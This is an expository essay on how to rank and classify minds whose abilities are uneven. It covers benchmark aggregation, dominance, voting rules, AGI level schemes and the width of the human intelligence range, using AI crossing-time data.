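Elo ratings enter the index through AA-Briefcase. The company sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 and converts every other rating with

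(Elo − 500) / 2,000

limited to the range from 0 to 1. At the test's weight of 15%, a lead of 400 Elo points adds 3 points to the index. A model above 2,500 would gain nothing more, so the conversion gives Elo a ceiling that it doesn't otherwise have. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. This keeps old scores stable, whereas Epoch lets them move as evidence accumulates. But the company reserves the right to change the conversion as models improve.

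In October 2026 version 5 replaced several more tests and removed GDPval-AA, on which Astra had done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score rose to 57, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still lists it at 57 in November. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, meant to track models over time on one continuous scale. Having both indexes makes sense because buyers need tests that distinguish current models, while people studying progress need scores that stay comparable when the tests change.

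## Ranking and classifying minds with uneven abilities

Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra on one version of the Artificial Analysis index and trailed it on another, because the two versions combined different abilities. Any total can mislead when abilities don't rise together. Here are three invented minds with scores out of 10.

| | Navigation | Memory | Language | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% on language, 20% on each of the others |
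|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Mind B | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Mind C | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Mind A ranks above mind B when language, navigation and memory have equal weights, but below it when language counts for 60%. If navigation and memory share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once language's weight passes 36%. Someone choosing a forest guide or a translator can set the weights to suit the job. But "more intelligent" doesn't refer to any particular job, so the weights behind such a claim are a convention, like the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure. Mind C is easier to place because A and B are both at least as good as C at everything.

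### Ranking only where one mind dominates

One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. No weighting of the abilities can then put the weaker mind ahead. Checking for dominance requires only ranking the minds on each ability separately, so the tester doesn't have to decide how many points of memory are worth one point of language.

The drawback is that most pairs may go unranked. Suppose two minds differ on k independent abilities, and each mind is equally likely to be the better one at each. The first mind is better at all of them with probability 2^(−k), and so is the second. The chance that either dominates is therefore

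2 × 2^(−k) = 2^(1−k)

If abilities vary independently and there are no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds is better than the other at every ability is 1 in 4 for three abilities, 1 in 512 for ten, and 1 in 131,072 for 18, the number of demand scales in ADeLe. In a group of 1,000 minds compared on 18 abilities, there would be about 996 for which no other mind in the group is better at all 18.

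Adding an ability to the list can stop one mind from dominating another, but it can't make one dominate unless the two were tied on every ability already listed. If the list included finding buried seeds, for example, probably no language model would dominate the crow. In the extreme case, where the list contains every possible environment, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other.

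Testers could rank more pairs by agreeing on a range of weights and ranking one mind above another only if it scores higher under every weighting in that range. In the example, A beats B whenever language counts for less than 30%, however testers divide the rest. People who disagree about the exact weights might still agree that language should count for less than 30%.

Correlation between abilities makes dominance far more common. If abilities follow normal curves and every pair of them has the same correlation r, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominates the other is

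2 × E[Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r)))^k]

where Z is a random number from the standard normal curve, E is the average over its values, and Φ(z) is the share of that curve below z. When r is 0, this gives 2^(1−k) again. When r is 0.5, it simplifies to 2/(k + 1), which is 10.5% for 18 abilities, or nearly 14,000 times the chance for independent ones.

### How strongly AI systems' abilities correlate

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three underlying factors accounted for 82% of the variation. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).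 If the training causes both differences, a model may not outperform its own earlier version in every ability. The sample was small, though, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

Later studies found stronger correlations. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu also cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found an average of 0.73 across 591 models. The table shows what these averages would imply if 18 abilities were correlated as strongly as the benchmarks.

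| Evidence | Average correlation | Chance that one of two models dominates the other |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent abilities) | 0 | 0.0008% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 0.56 | 14% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 0.73 | 29% |
| Zhu | 0.79 | 37% |

Even at 0.79, most pairs of models would remain unranked.

Part of the correlation exists because newer models tend to be better at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. For 18 abilities, that would reduce the chance of dominance from about 41% to 27%. So dominance is more useful for comparing this year's model with one from three years ago than for comparing two rivals released in the same month, the comparison most leaderboard readers want.

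The benchmarks may also correlate because they test similar things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a limitation of current testing, since many benchmarks may measure the same ability. Tests of learning over several weeks, or of handling objects, might correlate much less with these benchmarks.

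Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu reports that one recent study found eight, while the usual statistical rules find only one in Zhu's own data. Zhu also predicted models' scores on each benchmark from their results on the others. One factor did better than three with methods based on decision trees, but three did slightly better with the methods that fitted best. A single score therefore seems to lose some useful information even when the correlations are high.

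Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

### The generality of a single mind

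Correlations describe a set of minds, so they can't show whether a particular mind is a specialist. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues proposed a measure that can, by separating how capable a mind is from how consistently it succeeds on tasks up to its limit.

The measure starts with a difficulty h for every task, preferably calculated from the task itself, such as the number of smells an animal has to remember. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at difficulty h that the mind solves. Then

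capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(capability × (2H − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

where H is the average difficulty of the tasks the mind solves, with each difficulty level counted equally. Here are three invented minds, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the mind solves | Capability | H | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
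| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

All three have the same capability, but only the first is predictable, because it solves a task exactly when the difficulty is 5 or less. The last column gives generality on a scale from −1 to 1 to allow comparison between tests with different ranges of difficulty.

On a test of 23 mazes, 496 people had an average normalised generality of 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail easier mazes and solve harder ones. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

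The researchers also reanalysed results from the C-test, the letter-series test with calculated difficulties. The 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series but failed easy ones with a different kind of pattern, which an average score could easily have hidden.

For animals, the results depended on the task. People, macaques and six artificial neural networks had to recognise objects in distorted images that appeared for a tenth of a second. People were the most capable and the most general. On the easiest images, people and monkeys always scored above 60%, but none of the networks did so consistently. In another test, ten rats had to pick out a new smell from those they had already encountered, up to 72 in all. Most rats had a generality close to zero, because their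 success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember.

The rats' result could mean that they are inconsistent, or that the number of smells is a poor measure of difficulty for a rat, and the metric can't distinguish the two. The same doubt applies when a language model fails "easy" questions, since the questions may be easy only for people. The metric also covers only the tasks in the test, so a chess engine could get a perfect generality score on chess problems. A mind that solves only the very easiest tasks in every field would also get a perfect score. Generality therefore can't replace capability in a ranking, and a tester who reports both may find that they rank the same minds differently.

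### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Benchmarks often have no common unit, but each one can still rank the systems. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) therefore applies social choice theory, the study of voting rules, to benchmarking. It treats each benchmark's ranking as a vote and combines the votes using a voting rule.

Suppose three benchmarks rank system X first, Y second and Z third, while two others rank Y first, Z second and X third. Under the Borda rule, a system gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Y wins with 7 points, X gets 6 and Z gets 2. Under the Kemeny rule, the winner is the top system in the overall ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the benchmarks, summed over all five. That ranking is X, Y, Z, with four disagreements, so X wins.

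Without Z, X would have beaten Y by three benchmarks to two under both rules. Under the Borda rule, adding Z puts Y ahead of X, even though Z does worse than Y on every benchmark. Y's developer could therefore take first place by releasing a weaker model.

Arrow's theorem shows that some defect of this kind is unavoidable with a finite number of benchmarks. Alexander avoided this result by using infinitely many voters. As *ArrowFlow* (2026) summarises the theorem, no rule for combining rankings of three or more alternatives can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

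- If every benchmark ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.
- No single benchmark decides everything.

The theorem requires the rule to produce a consistent order for every possible set of votes. The Borda rule breaks the second condition, as the example shows. Deciding each pair by majority meets all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

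Such cycles could never arise if benchmarks agreed closely enough, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem in benchmarking. But benchmarks are least likely to agree when abilities are uneven, which is when a tester most needs a ranking rule.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that combine rankings, so it doesn't rule out averaging scores. Averaging uses the size of the differences between scores, which voting ignores. It always produces a consistent order, and adding Z can't change whether X is ahead of Y. But it makes sense only if ten points on one benchmark are worth a known number of points on another. Voting doesn't need that assumption, but it counts a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 50, and it gives a field with five benchmarks five votes.

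*ArrowFlow* also mentions a more favourable view of voting, in which the Borda and Kemeny rules each give the best estimate of a single true order if the benchmarks report that order with certain kinds of random error. This view suits five tests of the same skill. But tests of a crow and a chess engine disagree mainly because the two minds have different abilities, and there may be no true order to estimate.

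### Levels of AGI

Classifying minds requires less than ranking them, since two minds can share a class without either being better. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known scheme for AI, which classifies systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the six performance levels. Morris and colleagues have since renamed the fifth from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

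| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

A tester places a general system by comparing it with people on a wide range of cognitive tasks and finding the level it reaches on most of them. The range must include learning new tasks but needn't include physical ones. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that models such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they classed the models as "Emerging AGI".

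Classifying a system by its performance on "most" tasks can produce odd results. Suppose system P is at the 99th percentile on 51 tasks out of 100 and hopeless at the other 49, while Q is at the 89th percentile on all 100. If "most" means more than half, and P can learn new tasks, P is Exceptional and Q is only Competent, though many employers would prefer Q. The result also depends on which 100 tasks the tester chose. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous classification would need a standardised set of tasks, which didn't exist when they wrote.

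Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. In 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than three of the four radiologists it was compared with. Very few people are radiologists, so it was better than over 99% of people, but it might be only around the 75th percentile of those with the skill. Morris and colleagues sensibly use skilled adults as the comparison group, but four radiologists are too few to determine a percentile.

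According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects to classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general" and proposes five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. These levels would distinguish a chess engine from a program that plays a hundred games, but the tester must still decide what counts as a separate task.

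The scheme works best in the middle of its range. It has no obvious place for a crow, or for an AI system with a crow's abilities, because the lowest level for AI starts at the ability of an unskilled person. The top level has no upper limit, so it puts everything better than the best person in one class, which is also a problem with human norms.

### A checklist based on human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

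| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in every domain, so it dominates GPT-4 and no choice of weights can reverse their order. But GPT-5's total of 57% does depend on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If memory storage didn't count at all, it would score 63%. (These are results from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.)

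Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it couldn't retain anything new, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets a very strong domain hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would avoid this, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. That seems too harsh because it would hide all the progress between them.

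The choice of domains matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system with full marks in every other domain but none in sensory and motor ability would score only 0.5.

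Adding a domain can therefore change who gets 100%, but changing the weights can't unless a domain's weight is set to zero, because 100% requires full marks in every domain. So once the domains are settled, the definition is clearer as a pass mark than as a measure of how far a system has to go. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying the comparison group precisely, but points out that it doesn't say whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. The ten domains also stop at the level of an educated adult. A model that proved new theorems would still get 10 points for mathematics, the same as GPT-5. A crow would get nothing for reading or mathematics, and the test wouldn't measure most of what it does well.

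### Newer schemes with gates

Some newer schemes set a separate minimum for each ability instead of using a total. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines five levels, from AAI-0 for fixed automation to AAI-4 for full AGI. AAI-1 requires, among other things, success on at least half of a set of bounded tasks and the use of at least three tools. AAI-2 requires a system to keep improving itself for at least seven days in at least one field. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets similar minimums for families of abilities, such as memory and social interaction, and uses the worst result within each family.

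Gates of this kind preserve dominance, because a system at least as good as another on every measure can't fall into a lower class. They also prevent strength in one field from making up for weakness in another. But a brilliant system that never improves itself would remain at AAI-1, while a much less useful one that improves itself could reach AAI-2. Improving itself for seven days instead of six also raises a system a whole level. Another drawback of taking the worst result is that adding tests to a family can lower a system's score but never raise it.

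*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on *Levels of AGI* with a new taxonomy of human cognitive abilities. It argues that earlier efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Better human data would help to rank systems that are near the human level, but a taxonomy of human abilities could miss those that only machines or animals have.

### Kinds of mind without levels

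A taxonomy can sort systems into classes without ranking them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system may be capable but narrow, or general but dependent on constant human oversight, and neither type ranks above the other. Full AGI would combine all three properties at or above the top human level. The scheme is easy to apply to extreme cases, but someone still has to decide how much autonomy counts as high.

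Aaron Sloman proposed a much broader classification in his 1984 essay *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He expected many discontinuities, and rejected both a single sharp line between things with minds and things without, and a smooth scale from one to the other. For example, a system that can compare several plans before acting differs in structure from one that only reacts, however quickly or accurately it does so.

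To place a new mind in Sloman's space, researchers first describe what it can and can't do, then find the mechanisms that explain this. A crow and a robot that both find hidden food would share an ability but might belong in different places if one remembers locations and the other searches by smell. Herzing's profile of five dimensions also avoids a single ranking, but it still gives every organism a score on each dimension. Sloman's approach suits minds whose abilities have no counterpart in people. It is hard to apply in practice because he offered a programme of research rather than a finished map, and two testers could disagree about which differences in structure matter.

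Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies minds above the human level by the source of their advantage. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that vastly outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking.

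A tester could try to classify a system by running a single copy at human speed. If its advantage disappears, the advantage came from speed or numbers, and if not, at least some of it came from quality. But many AI systems would fit more than one class, since a developer can run the same model faster and in more copies. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that an AGI could achieve all three forms of superintelligence, and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. That goes too far, because a system that could one day run in a million copies isn't yet a collective superintelligence. Quality is also hard to test for, since Bostrom defines it without specifying which tasks would reveal it.

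### Risk thresholds

AI developers also classify their systems by the harm they could help to cause. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. A system reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create new ones.

The developer tests a new model on dangerous tasks in each field, judges what a capable user could do with it, and puts it in a higher class if the results in any one field warrant it. Hendrycks and colleagues' pass mark instead excludes a system that is weak in any domain. The rules differ because the first scheme measures danger, while the second measures whether a system matches a person. A system with poor memory may fall short of a person and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers.

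*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that policy should depend on high-stakes capabilities, such as fully autonomous AI research, rather than on whether a system counts as AGI. An AI system might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. This is a strong argument for anyone deciding which safeguards a model needs, but it is less useful for comparing two harmless systems, which would share the lowest class even if one were far more capable.

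A model may fail a test because of a poor prompt or too small a budget, so a failure doesn't prove that the model is below the threshold. A developer can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of, so a model with a new kind of dangerous ability could fall below every threshold.

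## How wide the human range is

Many schemes for classifying AI systems use people as reference points, such as an unskilled adult, a skilled adult at the 90th percentile and the best person alive. If these reference points are close together on a scale that also includes animals and machines, an AI system that matches the weakest people may soon outperform the strongest.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow human range in 2008, in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. His diagram places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a line of intelligence, with the last two side by side, and the line continues to the right. He wrote that people usually picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends because they deal socially only with other people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter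 had seen the diagram in 2006 and told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

A narrow human range seems to imply that AI would cross it quickly. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in which AI might reach the level of a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. There would then be no period when AI was about as useful as an ordinary employee, and people would have little warning of anything stronger.

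### The argument from similar brains

Yudkowsky judged how far apart people are by how differently their brains are built. He pointed out that Einstein's brain and the village idiot's contain the same parts, such as the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. He compared any genetic differences between the two men to minor adjustments to an engine, and said a chimpanzee couldn't tell the men apart.

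Mice also have those three brain parts, so the list doesn't show that people are unusually alike. Brain size supports the argument better. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. On a logarithmic scale, that difference is about 12 times the standard deviation among people, and nearly everyone is within three standard deviations of the human average.

People look less alike when their brain volumes are compared directly. Scott Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cm³, a gap of 450 cm³. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500 cm³, so the smallest brain in the sample was 550 to 775 cm³ larger than a chimpanzee's. He treats this comparison as very weak evidence about intelligence, which seems right, since jackdaws matched gorillas on the cylinder task despite having brains 94 times smaller.

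In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, argues that the similarity between brains is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better one. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that share one design. Some reach hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely crawl. A slow one may need only an afternoon's work on its fuel tank to catch up. But an engineer whose first home-made car crawls at the same speed may be two centuries from matching the fast ones, because the broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work that the home-made car lacks.

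The most intelligent people may be better copies of the same human design, rather than have a better design. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in intelligence even if the brain's design were hard to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity. Grace replied that more and less able brains must also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal.

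This is a convincing answer to the claim that similar brains imply a quick crossing of the human range, but it doesn't show that people are far apart. As Scott Alexander points out, mutations explain why people differ, but not why those differences should be more than trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

### The evidence from performance

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* claims that the human range is large compared with the space below it, measured by performance on tasks people care about. In a 1957 study, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people had all chosen their field, so the whole population presumably varies even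 more.

The Putnam scores are weaker evidence than they look. Most people would score zero, and so would a crow, so the contest can't show how far below its floor each of them is. Any task this hard makes ordinary people look close to animals. An extreme example would be a test that counts how many times someone has discovered general relativity, since almost all people and all animals would get the same score of zero.

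The laboratory figures have a different problem, because small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. Suppose a project succeeds only if a researcher gets eight separate steps right. Someone with a 60% chance at each step finishes 1.7% of projects, and someone with an 80% chance finishes 16.8%. The second researcher is a third better at each step but finishes ten times as many projects. AI Impacts is unsure how much such multiples reflect general ability rather than learning or traits such as persistence.

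### How long AI took to cross the range

AI Impacts also collected the dates when AI systems entered and left the human range at particular tasks. The last column of the table shows how much of the time between the first known attempt and the end point AI spent within the human range.

| Task | Start | End | Crossing time | Share of the time since the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program at a beginner's Elo rating, 800 | 2006: a program rated above the best human | About 49 years | Nearly all |
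| English draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | About 38 years | About 88% |
| Go | By 1987: programs are better than beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years | Over 60% |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat a new player | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 20 years | Nearly all |
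| Naming the object in a photograph, with five guesses | 2012: a program beats the median of five untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 years | At most 18% |

The evidence for some of the start dates is weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 rating from an unsourced graph. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) relies on private conversations for the claim that early programs without access to hidden information could beat new players. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives 33 years as the minimum because the strength of the 1956 program is uncertain.

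The end dates also depend on definitions. The computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the end date, when a Swedish list rated a program at 2902, against Kasparov's 2851. This comparison assumes that the computer and human rating scales have the same zero point.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) combines two results. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie in May 2017, and a later version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later version should win more than half of its games against him, assuming the odds of winning multiply across the two matchups.

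StarCraft's end point is below the top of the human range and comes from the sequel, StarCraft II. In that game, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar later placed within the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, or roughly the best 135. Many observers complained that it had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

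Even with a generous margin for error, decades are far longer than the single day in Scott Alexander's illustration. Chess programs also didn't improve much faster after passing the best human players. They gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program was rated 3558.

But the crossing can look sudden if the human range is defined more narrowly. Scott Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing because of Go. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. By this measure, AI went from below all professionals to the top in six months.

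Recognising objects in photographs best fits Yudkowsky's view of a narrow human range, since researchers worked for at least 14 years to match untrained people and needed only three more to match a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) notes that few people practise this task, so nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do. The upper limit of the human range comes from one annotator with a 5.1% error rate. If people competed at the task professionally, as they do at chess, that limit might be much higher and the crossing longer. Doctors train for years to recognise diabetic eye disease in images. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that programs started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it.

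### Why crossing took so long

Scott Alexander wanted to reconcile these decades with his sense that the gap between a mouse and a person must be far larger than any gap between people. He considered three explanations besides harmful mutations.

Human brains may be badly suited to tasks such as chess. By analogy, a child whose powerful computer is locked to run only Minecraft could build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it would be very slow, however fast the computer. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while strong players use more of their brains' power directly. On this view, a beginner plays chess about as badly as possible, which leaves hardly any room below the human range for a mouse. One objection is that driving uses abilities that evolution did build, such as recognising objects and steering around them, yet in 2017 self-driving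 cars still seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

AI might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which would keep its overall performance within the human range for a long time. A self-driving car has excellent reflexes but may drive badly on ice. Alexander finds this plausible but is surprised that the average falls in the human range so often.

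His remaining explanation is that Hofstadter was right and human intelligence really does vary widely. On an invented "zoological IQ" scale, he gives a mouse 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gained four points a year, it would take five years to match the chimpanzee and about 37 to get from the village idiot to Einstein. He thinks this explanation fits the data best, though he finds it shocking. It also has the worrying implication that, if evolution raised intelligence that far in a short time, more intelligence may be easy to add once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

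*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* separates competence from the ability to learn. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, so his lead over a casual player comes mostly from practice. According to the essay, people with equal background knowledge and motivation should learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, apart from some whose brains have the equivalent of a broken part.

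This is a good objection to treating the distance from beginner to champion as a range of intelligence. Chollet's measure, which rewards efficient learning, would also put AlphaGo far below Lee Sedol, whom it defeated, because AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach his level and he had played about 50,000. The crossing times measure how quickly engineers produced competent systems. They don't show when, or whether, those systems learned as efficiently as people.

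### Language models and the 2025 exchange

Language models have crossed parts of the human range much faster than chess programs did. On Maxim Lott's unpublished puzzles, the best scores rose from an IQ of about 90 in early 2024 to 136 in July 2026, or roughly from the 25th percentile to the 99th. In mathematics, two systems based on language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. These tests use short, clearly stated problems, so they don't measure how long models take to cross the human range in a whole profession.

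In 2025 someone wrote on social media that the idea of a "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein had proved completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that AI had reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o or o1, and that the period in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

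The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that this claim was the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being very wrong about AI. Another participant asked what evidence had refuted it, since the 2008 essay was about how small human differences are compared with what is possible. Shlegeris conceded that he had been sloppy, but Yudkowsky told him he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said that he himself had been "wrong about how long it would take" to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, and hadn't been discussing how much space lies above that.

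He gave up his prediction about time but kept his claim about the range of intelligence above the human level. His concession seems right, because although five years is short compared with the time chess took, in an earlier debate he had used "fast" to mean a rise in capability over weeks or hours.

Some participants attributed the slow crossing of the human range to the way developers train language models. The models learn by imitating human text, and text by ordinary people is plentiful, so they quickly reach roughly that level. Examples of brilliant work are much scarcer, and going further takes new research. If so, an AI system that learned in another way might still cross the range quickly. Others replied that measured performance has risen steadily as developers added computation, with no obvious slowdown at the human level. The first explanation is plausible, but anyone who uses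 it to defend the original prediction is limiting that prediction to systems that nobody has built.

### The choice of unit

A reader of the 2008 essay distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but expected the two scales to agree fairly well. The crossing times suggest that they often don't, and measuring the human range in other units gives different widths again.

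People fill the whole range of a ranked scale by definition, but they look much more alike when measured by raw output. In 1935, David Wechsler, the psychologist who later designed the Wechsler intelligence tests, compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a natural zero, including running. The best usually did only two to three times as well as the worst.

Wechsler's ratios of highest to lowest depend on how many people one includes. The extremes of a thousand people are roughly three standard deviations from the average. If the ratio between those extremes is 2 and the ability follows a normal curve, the standard deviation is a ninth of the average. The ratio then rises to 5 at six standard deviations, which about one person in a billion reaches. If the ratio among a thousand people is 3, the lower end reaches zero at six standard deviations and the ratio becomes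 infinite.

In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 attempts to learn to pick the odd object out of a group, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best human group needed 138. Whether the monkeys and children were further apart than the two human groups depends on whether the scores are subtracted or divided. The gap between monkeys and children is larger by subtraction (710 attempts, against 622 between the human groups) but smaller by division (1.9 times as many attempts, against 5.5 times). The human groups differed in age, so the gap between them isn't a range of adult ability.

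The human range can also be measured in computing power. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. Going from a beginner's 800 to 2882, the highest human rating on record, would therefore take about 35 to 70 doublings, or at least tens of billions of times as much hardware. Real programs needed less hardware because programmers also improved the algorithms.

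Grace contrasts this with a very rough figure for people. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, and extending that relationship suggests that doubling the size of a brain would add about 300 Elo points. Nobody has a brain twice the average size, so this estimate goes well beyond the data. But if an AI system improved that steeply with hardware, it would cover the human range in chess with seven doublings of computing power, an increase of only about 120 times.

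## How fast AI capability ranges are moving

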